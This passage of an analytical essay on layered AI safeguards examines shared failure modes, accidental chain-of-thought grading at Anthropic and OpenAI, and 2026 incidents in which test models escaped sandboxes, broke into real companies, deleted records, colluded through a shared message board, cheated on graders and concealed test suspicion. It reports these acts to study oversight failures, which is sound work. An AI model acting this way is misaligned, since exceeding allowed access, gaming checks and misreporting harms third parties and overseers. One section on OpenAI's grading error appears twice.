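| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

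RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training are the easiest to adopt because they fit into the way companies already train models. They share five of the seven failure modes, so a single condition, such as early deception, could defeat all three even if a developer used them together.

Dung and Mai give a separate argument for each entry. RLHF is vulnerable to capability jumps because people cannot accurately judge work far beyond their own skills. It is vulnerable to early deception because a model could behave well in training to avoid being changed. Researchers have produced emergent misalignment in models trained with RLHF, so RLHF evidently does not prevent it. Dung and Mai enter "no" for collusion under RLHF because the feedback comes directly from people, and no small group of them has much influence. With RLAIF, the model could collude with the AI that judges it. Weak-to-strong training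 uses each generation of AI to train the next, so it could fail if a new generation were suddenly much more capable than the last.

Dung and Mai judge that early deception would not make debate fail, partly because honest strategies win in some mathematical results. But a human judge still has to follow the argument, and they compare this to asking a gorilla to judge a debate between people. Representation engineering avoids that problem by working on the model's internals. However, engineers apply it after the model has gained its abilities, when a deceptive model might already be able to trick them. Scientist AI and iterated amplification both have major drawbacks. Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification needs a person to divide up every task.

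The entries are all judgements, not measurements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory. A "yes" means only that the technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition. It doesn't indicate how likely the condition is, or how often the technique would then fail. So we can't work out β from the fact that five of the seven failure modes are shared.

Dung and Mai cite one experiment in which several techniques failed together. Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave a model a "backdoor", a hidden tendency to misbehave only when its instructions contained a particular trigger. Training on good examples, training against adversarial inputs and RLHF were not enough to remove it. The experiment shows that a joint failure is possible, but not how often one would happen without a planted backdoor.

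The table also differs from the text in places, even in the conference proceedings version. In the table, iterated amplification is not prone to early deception or collusion, but in the text Dung and Mai write that it may be prone to both. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two. That would weaken their case for it, which is that it has so few. For Scientist AI, they mark capability jumps as "unclear" in the table but count them as a failure mode in the text. Neither discrepancy affects the overlap between RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training.

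### People, code and hardware in common

The failure modes that Dung and Mai list mostly come from design flaws. Implementation errors can also cause safeguards to fail together, because people have to build and run all of them.

Fallible bottlenecks, which *AI Survival Stories* uses to cast doubt on oversight, also matter here. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) call this problem bottlenecking. They argue that any bottleneck, whether a programmer, a regulator or a device that cuts the power, can realistically be only so reliable.

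A bottleneck limits how reliable each safeguard can be, but the limit on the whole scheme depends on whether the safeguards share the same bottleneck. Suppose a scheme has four safeguards, each with a different bottleneck that independently fails 1% of the time. All four bottlenecks then fail together in one case in 100 million. If the four safeguards share a single bottleneck, they all fail together in one case in 100.

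Different safeguards within one company could easily have the same bottlenecks, though Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne do not claim that they do. The same team might write the code for the sandbox and the monitor, run both on the same computers and have one manager approve changes to them. Separate companies can also share a bottleneck if they use the same outside contractor for testing.

### A system that looks for gaps

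The beta-factor model was made for faults and accidents, which do not seek out weak points as a capable AI system with harmful aims might. Suppose there are 10,000 ways to attempt some harm, and only one gets past all four layers. A system that chose at random would succeed, on average, once in 10,000 attempts. A system that could work out which way was open might succeed on its first attempt, even though no layer had become weaker. Tests against random errors would therefore underestimate the risk.

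In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues argue that if an AI system's goals conflict with people's, alignment has already failed, and the same conflict makes the system harder to oversee. The system is then the common cause of both problems. This worry applies only if the system is both misaligned and capable enough to find a gap before anyone stops it. If it has to search by trial and error, monitors have a chance to notice each failed attempt.

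### Designing safeguards to differ

Developers can try to make layers fail for different reasons. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a process with explicit requirements for diversity, set rules for communication, and isolation between teams. Isolation alone is not enough, since Knight and Leveson's students also worked in isolation and still made the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson did not reject diversity, but they suggested that software might need techniques equivalent to those of hardware designers, who look for common failure modes and change their designs to remove them.

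Conflicting outputs from two safeguards can also warn of a problem. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and the crew could land safely using backup procedures. An AI developer could likewise pause a model whenever two different monitors gave conflicting reports about what it was doing, but this would not help if both monitors made the same mistake.

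Dung and Mai argue that a technique with unusual failure modes can be worth more than a more reliable one that shares its failure modes with other techniques. The beta-factor example supports this. Four layers with β at 0.1 fail together about 1% of the time. Adding a fifth layer that fails 30% of the time, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce this to about 0.3%, while adding one that fails only 10% of the time but shares the common cause would leave it at about 1%.

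Dung and Mai suggest combining debate with representation engineering. According to their table, debate can handle early deception, which might defeat representation engineering. Representation engineering can handle capability jumps, collusion, emergent misalignment and hard evaluation, all of which might defeat debate. Both remain prone to bad generalisation. Dung and Mai omit this weakness of representation engineering from their discussion, although they include it in their table and their analysis of the technique.

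Nobody has yet shown that the combination works. Dung and Mai know of no highly capable general system that uses debate, and they consider it an open question whether debate works in practice. Researchers would also have to fit debate into the usual way of training models and find out whether a small amount of debate training could prevent early deception.

Even if the two techniques are compatible, the combination has little redundancy. Under five of the seven conditions, the table lists only one technique as still working. If early deception and collusion occurred together, deception could defeat representation engineering while collusion defeated debate. They may well occur together, since a model that deceives its developers might also collude with another model.

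Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders had received the chain of thought during part of the reinforcement learning for several released models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. No one caught these errors until after the models were released.

OpenAI concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have had substantial effects. It compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that could not, and found no easily measured difference in the rewards they gave. A score for how well monitors could use the models' reasoning stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. For another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training and found the score unaffected. Various properties of the reasoning also did not change in experiments where OpenAI had deliberately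 let graders read it, even though all but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models.

Redwood saw an early draft and mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. He explained the remaining 20% with a hypothetical case in which a model mentioned a dangerous aim in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader marked it down only in those. They would make up about 1 in 67,000 of all attempts, too few to show up in OpenAI's comparison of graders. But in a large enough training run, even this weak pressure might teach the model to stop mentioning the aim without changing the overall monitoring score. He thought it plausible but unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the error had led the models to suppress statements of this or some other worrying kind.

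An outsider could not judge how likely that was without knowing how much reinforcement learning OpenAI had done, which is a commercial secret. OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing, but some claims still rested on evidence it did not share. The reviewer said the case looked very reasonable to a reader who trusted OpenAI to have resolved those points honestly, but was "absolutely not convincing" to one who assumed it had been selective with its evidence.

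He also warned against paying too much attention to this mistake. Developers sometimes train models on text from earlier models, which can pass on misleading habits of reasoning, and training on final answers can also affect the reasoning. Both may matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. The automated scan at least gives OpenAI a way to prevent a repetition. It can check every attempt, whereas an inspector checking 100 at random would have had about a 78% chance of finding a grader that scored 1.5% of them.

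## Implementation errors on record at AI developers

In 2019 researchers at OpenAI were training GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that people liked (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). People compared samples of the model's writing, and a second program learned to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then trained GPT-2 to write text that this program scored highly, while a penalty in the scoring kept its writing close to ordinary English.

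A reorganisation of the code then introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text people would like least. That alone would usually have produced obvious gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the output stayed fluent. Raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the mistake only after training had finished.

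The error spoiled a training run. The researchers suggested letting any rater stop the training, as a worker at Toyota can stop the assembly line by pulling a cord. That would have worked because anyone who read the output could see that something had gone wrong.

### Reasoning exposed to graders

Some of the errors that developers have disclosed since then were much harder to notice, because the models kept producing normal work. Several of these errors let graders see a model's chain of thought, which can make it unreliable evidence for monitors. Suppose a model writes that it will fake a test result and then fakes it. If the grader sees only the result, it may reward the cheating, but a monitor can still find the written plan. If the grader also reads the plan, it will probably give the attempt a lower score. The model can then raise its score by not cheating, or by cheating without writing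 the plan down, which leaves no written plan for a monitor to find.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has exposed reasoning in this way more than once. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by the independent AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes three cases (CoT is short for chain of thought). In the largest, a technical error let the reward function read the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview in about 8% of training episodes. The same error had already affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on the post, the error affected only training tasks that involved using a computer through its graphical interface, office work, or a small set of scientific and technical problems.

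A separate, earlier error had exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic noticed that error and reported it in the document released with the model, but missed another in the same model that was roughly 800 times as common. Redwood's main criticism is that the first discovery should have led Anthropic to change its development process, at least enough to rule out a second error of the same kind.

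The third case involved an older model, Opus 4, and seems to have come from unclear priorities. Anthropic had not decided whether to keep reasoning away from the graders. The case is a poor example of an implementation error because there was no definite plan to carry out wrongly.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update*, published on 7 April 2026, disclosed the 8% error. The error did limited damage to the company's stated conclusions because, as Redwood notes, Anthropic's argument about risk did not rely much on the chain of thought. Redwood adds that it does not treat the errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work, and believes the company takes more care over the parts of its plan that matter most. But the errors made the models' behaviour harder to interpret. If a model misbehaves and its reasoning looks innocent, researchers may wrongly conclude that it made a mistake. The problem can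 also spread, because developers may use text from one model to start training the next.

It is hard to tell how much the exposure changed the models. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that when researchers examined Mythos Preview's internal activity, the model appeared to suspect a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down. Its written reasoning was therefore incomplete, but the results don't show that the training error was the cause. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Claude models put much less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models do. He attributes this mainly to other features of Anthropic's training, such as the models' habit of doing some of their thinking in the final answer.

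The risk update itself contained an error. Three days after publishing it, Anthropic corrected a passage to make clear that it had run mock attacks on one key component of its monitoring system, not on the full system. The monitoring had not changed, but outsiders now had less evidence that it worked.

### What a hundred checks can find

Redwood argues that a simple inspection would probably have caught the 8% error. Somebody could have taken 100 random samples of exactly what the reward function received and looked for reasoning that should not have been there. If a fault affects a share f of the samples, and an inspector looks at n of them at random, then:

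chance of finding the fault = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a fault affects 8% of samples, an inspector who checks 100 at random would find eight bad ones on average. The chance of finding none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000, so the inspector would almost certainly find the fault. If the fault affects 0.01% of samples, the chance of finding it in 100 checks is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1%. The inspector would need to check about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of finding it.

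The calculation assumes that the inspector recognises every bad sample. This hardly matters for a common fault. If the inspector overlooked half of the bad samples, 100 checks would still reveal the 8% fault about 98% of the time. But an inspector who did not know that graders should never see the reasoning would find nothing, however many samples they read. Redwood's estimate assumes that somebody has explained that aim clearly.

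Choosing where to look can make a rare fault easier to find. The smaller error was concentrated near the end of training, and Redwood suggests that auditors pay special attention to stages with a large influence on the final model. If, hypothetically, a fault affected 0.01% of samples overall and all of them fell within the last 1% of training, it would affect 1% of the samples in that stretch, and checking 100 of them would have about a 63% chance of finding it. Developers can also automate the search by changing only the model's reasoning in a transcript and seeing whether the score changes, which would show that the grader is reading the reasoning.

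Redwood estimates that noticing the error when it affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken one person a few hours, and that a process to catch most faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. Redwood, which is outside the company, speculates that many groups were building training environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. The size of the fault is consistent with this, since a competent inspection of 100 samples would almost certainly have found it.

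### OpenAI's scan of its past training

OpenAI made a similar mistake. Its graders received the chain of thought during part of the reinforcement learning for several models. OpenAI had already released those models when it discovered the problem by running a new automated system for detecting this kind of exposure on earlier training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the company's account. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts.

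OpenAI concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have had substantial effects. It compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that could not, and found no easily measured difference in the rewards they gave. A score for how well monitors could use the models' reasoning stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. For another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training and found the score unaffected. It also cited experiments in which training had put direct pressure on the reasoning. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models, and the properties the researchers measured did not change.

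Redwood saw an early draft and mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the error would otherwise have raised about deploying the models. To see why some concern remained, suppose a model mentioned a dangerous aim in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only then. This would affect about 1 in 67,000 of all attempts, too few to show up in OpenAI's comparison of graders. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, but 0.1% of 1.5% is 0.0015%.) In a large enough training run, though, even this weak pressure might teach the model to stop mentioning the aim without changing the overall monitoring score. The reviewer thought it plausible but unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the error had led the models to suppress worrying statements of this kind.

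An outsider could not judge how likely that was without knowing how much reinforcement learning OpenAI had done, which is a commercial secret. OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before it published, but some claims still rested on evidence it did not share. The reviewer wrote that the case looked very reasonable to a reader who gave OpenAI the benefit of the doubt, but was "absolutely not convincing" to one who assumed that the company had selected its evidence.

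The reviewer also warned against focusing too much on this mistake. Developers sometimes train models on text from earlier models, which can pass on misleading habits of reasoning, and training on final answers can also affect the reasoning. Both may matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. The new scan gives OpenAI a way to prevent a repeat. Someone checking 100 random attempts would have had about a 78% chance of finding a grader that scored 1.5% of all attempts, and an automated system can check far more.

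### Anthropic's open test environments

The chain-of-thought errors damaged evidence about the models. In 2026 several mistakes in containment led to break-ins at real organisations.

Developers test how well their models can hack to learn which safeguards the models need. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic used exercises built by a contractor, Irregular, and told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the test machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions also didn't limit where the model could search for the flag.

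On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models, Anthropic began looking for such cases and stopped all cyber evaluations. It identified three incidents the next day. The earliest dated from April, so the misconfiguration had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic was at first able to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

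Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It had taken place in January. The July search had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic then ran a much wider search and found no further case of similar or greater severity. Reuters reported the disclosure of the fourth case on 9 September.

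| Model | What happened | Known effects | Did the model stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task | Unauthorised access | It attacked after failing to abort |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, in four separate runs | Took credentials, reached a database with several hundred rows of live data and deleted records | No, although its reasoning recognised the company as real |
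| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package on a public registry | The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | No |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Access to unrelated accounts | Yes, once its reasoning concluded that the target was real |

Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and monitoring that normally guard against misuse because it wanted to measure what the models could do. That left containment and the models' own training, so once containment failed, the outcome depended on whether each model held back. However, the test machines were separate from Anthropic's sensitive internal systems and customer data. In the Mythos 5 case, the registry's own security system provided another safeguard by removing the package after about an hour.

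In July Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models' written reasoning treated the systems they attacked as parts of the exercise. In September Anthropic withdrew much of that judgement and said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. It now faulted the models for reading evidence in a way that favoured carrying on and for pursuing the task recklessly.

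The change of view came partly from re-running the models from points within the original transcripts, after editing the evidence they saw. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5 clearer evidence that its environment was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was more responsive, and went ahead significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most of its re-runs.

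Anthropic also tested whether its safeguards would have caught the three main incidents. Its new live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The classifiers that ship with another model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents, and those in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads the chain of thought after the event missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. The same biased reasoning would have caused both alignment and that monitor to fail, and shared causes like this make it unsafe to multiply the layers' failure rates.

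Since then, Anthropic has hardened its test environments, extended its monitoring and set conditions that contractors must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It has also added a test in which the exercise is deliberately misconfigured and has no permitted solution. In a simulation of this kind, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how well these rates predict real-world behavior, but the rates are some evidence that a similar containment mistake could still lead to harm.

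Meta had trouble with the same contractor. Its model Muse Spark exploited a flaw in an outside company's service during an evaluation, and a Meta spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to News Anyway, which cites Business Insider. The two companies had separate models and staff, but both trusted the same supplier to set up the boundary. Either company could have caught the supplier's mistake if it had checked the boundary for itself before testing began.

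### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in that prompted Anthropic's review followed a longer series of errors. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking tasks. Each agent worked in a sandbox that OpenAI intended to isolate from the internet, but it could install software through an internal service that fetched packages from outside. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how agents found previously unknown flaws in that service, reached the internet and, looking for solutions to their tasks, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

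The flaws were in another company's software, and OpenAI could not have fixed them before anyone knew of them. But OpenAI did make some of the surrounding decisions. It had given many agents the same login to the package service, which they used to leave notes for one another, although OpenAI meant them to work separately. It had also switched off the safeguards it uses in its public products, so that the test would show the models' full capabilities. Its system for monitoring the chain of thought did not cover these evaluations.

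OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note asking others for a missing file. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the package service, and around that time an internal team noticed the notes and some of the forbidden access. On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package service as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

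On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the package service. Investigators found that somebody or something had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, removed the shared login from new work, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders handling the incident did not yet understand the message board's significance. The next day, agents found another way to leave notes and another flaw through which they could reach the internet.

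The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, more than six weeks after agents first reached the internet. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It did not connect the attack to its agents until 20 July, after an alert the day before about suspicious activity on its own systems. By then, agents had also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

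In these events, the monitoring relay failed at its later steps. On 27 June the tool detected something, and people received the alert and correctly identified its source but let the run continue, so a better detector would not have changed their decision. In late May people saw the behaviour, but the leaders who dealt with the July crash never learned how important it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

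Some barriers worked for a time. OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet before the agent found a way around them. Some agents read the message board and declined to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But their actions could not protect Hugging Face while other agents carried on, and what one agent discovered was soon available to the rest.

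OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of the agents' persistence to the test itself. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already obtained the right flag by cheating. They continued because the published description of the test led them to expect the grader to also check how they had found it. OpenAI's internal version did not check this, so the extra effort did not improve their scores.

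OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also says that adding the public product's instructions and surrounding software can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test. These results suggest that OpenAI already had useful safeguards and had failed to apply them. But they may overstate how well those safeguards would have worked. OpenAI used hindsight to improve its monitor's ability to recognise this behaviour for the investigation, and a monitor should do well on a case its builders have studied.

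Gaps in monitoring are especially dangerous when the monitored model can look for them. Redwood, criticizing Anthropic, says that such controls are roughly as effective as their weakest point, since a capable model might learn which small part of its activity nobody watches. Before July, OpenAI was monitoring many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal coding agents. It was not monitoring the evaluation that the Hugging Face agents were in, so they did not need to look for a gap.

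### Two pauses

OpenAI's repairs delayed training. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI said that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run remained on hold. That hold was partly unrelated to the incident, because early evidence suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability.

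OpenAI began requiring stronger sandboxes for any work that runs model-written code. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable and designed new network controls so that one compromised part would not give access to the internet. It also required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools, for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two involved in the incident. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June because staff must now pause if they remain uncertain. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

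On 20 September, about a month after that announcement, the DNS configuration weakness described earlier gave a model in training limited access to the internet. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), reports that the agent got past a filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Gioino, in *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026), counts this as OpenAI's second training pause in three months.

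The known consequences were far smaller than in July, and OpenAI responded much more broadly than in June, when testing continued after a similar sign. The company has since added the automatic pause and the ban on live internet access in training described earlier. Even so, a faulty filter had let a model through after weeks of work on the barriers. OpenAI had warned in its August technical report that such gaps often appear through human error, or through several unrelated changes over days or weeks, so testing a boundary once is not enough.

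### Gaps in the record

These cases support step 2 of the argument, because they show that skilled and well-funded developers have made implementation errors in training, containment and monitoring, and have sometimes repeated them. Estimating a failure rate from these cases is much harder.

Outsiders mostly learn about errors that developers look for and then choose to publish. Anthropic searched its transcripts only after OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI found its accidental grading only after building a tool to detect it. A company that never looked for such errors would have a cleaner record. News Anyway cites a tally of seven containment incidents each for OpenAI and Anthropic, and one each for Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot. Those numbers may reflect how much each company tests and discloses as well as how careful it is.

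Independent investigators can help, but the developer may decide what they examine. METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That week includes the break-in and the agents' collaboration, but not the sighting in late May, the decision of 27 June, the incomplete repairs in early July or the alert on 19 July. Most of what is publicly known about the human errors therefore comes from OpenAI itself. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wider access, including transcripts from outside the period of its incidents and interviews in which employees may share confidential information.

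Investigators with access to the agents' records may still not get a reliable answer, because there is too much material for people to read and the AI tools used to search it can miss things. Gioino reports that Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, called the tools investigators used on these records "super, super unreliable". Anthropic's first search, which also relied on AI, missed the January incident.

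The figures that developers publish rarely have a useful denominator. Anthropic's July review found six runs with break-ins among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. Its later search found seven among roughly 481 million transcripts, or about 1 in 69 million. The second rate is lower because that search covered a vast amount of material unrelated to hacking, not because the models had become safer. Neither figure gives the chance that an engineer will misconfigure a test, which would require a count of all the tests that engineers set up, or the chance that a misconfigured test will lead to a break-in, which would require a count of the runs that really had internet access. The 8% in the Mythos Preview case measures how far one error spread, not how often developers make such errors.

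Successes are also harder to count than failures, because there may be many that nobody thought worth publishing. OpenAI describes one involving a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which it first released to a limited group inside the company under monitoring. The monitoring revealed unwanted behaviour that earlier tests had missed, which is the purpose of defence in depth. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen and strengthened the safeguards.

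Several of the incidents also combine human error with the model's behaviour. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the Hugging Face break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as planned, but they would also have done less harm if every model had stopped once it had good evidence that its target was real. Anyone compiling a database of "implementation errors" would have to decide how to classify such cases. The database would also be a poor guide to more capable systems, because the damage from an open connection depends on what the model does with it.

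## Whether reliability can be shown before building

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic do not give a failure rate for the safety scheme of a more capable future model. A developer can try to show that such a scheme is reliable by testing it, arguing from its design, or proving mathematically that it will hold. Testing requires a built system, so only arguments and proofs are possible before then. In practice, developers test each model they build and argue that the results will still hold when the model gets more freedom or a successor replaces it.

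### What a clean test record can show

Suppose a developer runs n trials of a system and none of them fails. If the true chance of failure in each trial is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer can then ask how high p could be before a clean record became surprising, meaning that it had less than a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

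If a safety scheme goes through n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the developer therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the scheme fails once, the developer needs about 47,000 trials in total. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the trials cannot show that.

Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. At that rate, an agent that carried out a million tasks a day would fail about 100 times a day. That might be tolerable if each failure spoiled a spreadsheet, but not if each were a break-in.

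Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

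Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long testing for this kind of reliability would take. For a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, the expected wait for a single failure is about 1.1 million years with one copy on test. Testing 10,000 copies reduces the wait to 114 years, but the cost of such systems rarely allowed more than ten.

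Engineers usually fix bugs as they find them in testing, and they can use statistical models to project how much more reliable the program will become with each fix. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failing on an input had fallen from 98% to under 0.1% as testers removed its bugs. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing.

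The most troublesome faults tend to show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it does less good. Littlewood and Strigini describe the testing of a military command and control system in which the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and they note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix could make a system.

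Suppose someone starts by treating every possible failure rate for a system as equally likely. After t years without a failure, the chance of another s years without one is t/(t + s). One year without a failure therefore gives only a 50% chance that the next will be the same, and raising that to 99% takes 99 such years. Someone with good reasons to expect a low rate can be more confident sooner, but the extra confidence comes from those reasons, not from the years without failure.

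Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining different sorts of evidence would help but not solve the problem. Three years later, in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, Strigini and Fenton (1996) still considered it impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before software went into use. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that an industrial safety standard, IEC 61508, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical class of software, while accepting that such testing can hardly demonstrate the highest levels of reliability.

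### Trials that do not represent real use

An AI developer can run more trials than an aircraft manufacturer because copies of a model cost little. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for break-ins. If a developer ran that many trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 160 million.

But the bound would mean little unless the trials resembled the situations in which the model would be used. Littlewood and Strigini say any prediction from tests depends on this. They add that the same program can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another. Somebody also has to decide whether each trial succeeded. Butler and Finelli point out that this can take much longer than the trial, and if an automated grader does it, the grader's mistakes limit what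 the trials can show.

The problem is worse if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model recognises 99% of its tests and always behaves well when it does. Out of 30,000 clean trials, only 300 give information about how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, so the upper bound on its failure rate in those cases rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. If the model recognises every test, the trials give no useful bound.

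Mythos Preview appeared to suspect a test in about 29% of the transcripts that researchers examined. The remaining 71% are unlikely to be a random sample of situations, because a convincing request for help with a spreadsheet is easier to stage than a convincing chance to take over a company's computers. The tests that a model recognises may therefore be the ones about the worst harms. If the sample were random, losing the other 29% of trials would hardly matter, because 30,000 trials would shrink to 21,300 and the bound would be about 1 in 7,100.

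The Indian Express reports that under OpenAI's September guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set levels of recognition that would block further progress. A developer who relied on the chain of thought to detect this could miss many cases, since Mythos Preview often did not write there that it suspected a test. Models can also mistake real situations for tests, as Anthropic's seemed to do when they broke into real companies.

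Reliability is also hard to show for a new model because most of the evidence comes from its predecessors. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model was less honest with users about what it had done than GPT-6 Astra, and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI's tests caught the change, but no number of trials on GPT-6 Astra would have revealed it.

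New abilities also create new ways to fail. A model that cannot find unknown flaws in software cannot use one to escape a sandbox, however badly aligned it is, so its clean record is no evidence of how a successor that can find them would behave.

One response is to ask for new evidence at each step. In December 2026 the Greek news site InfoCom reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had proposed that companies show they have adequate safeguards before a model passes each set level of capability. At the first level, the criteria would focus on how well people can monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

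The levels would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without reaching the level that requires new evidence, unless other tests picked up the improvement.

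### How a safety case works

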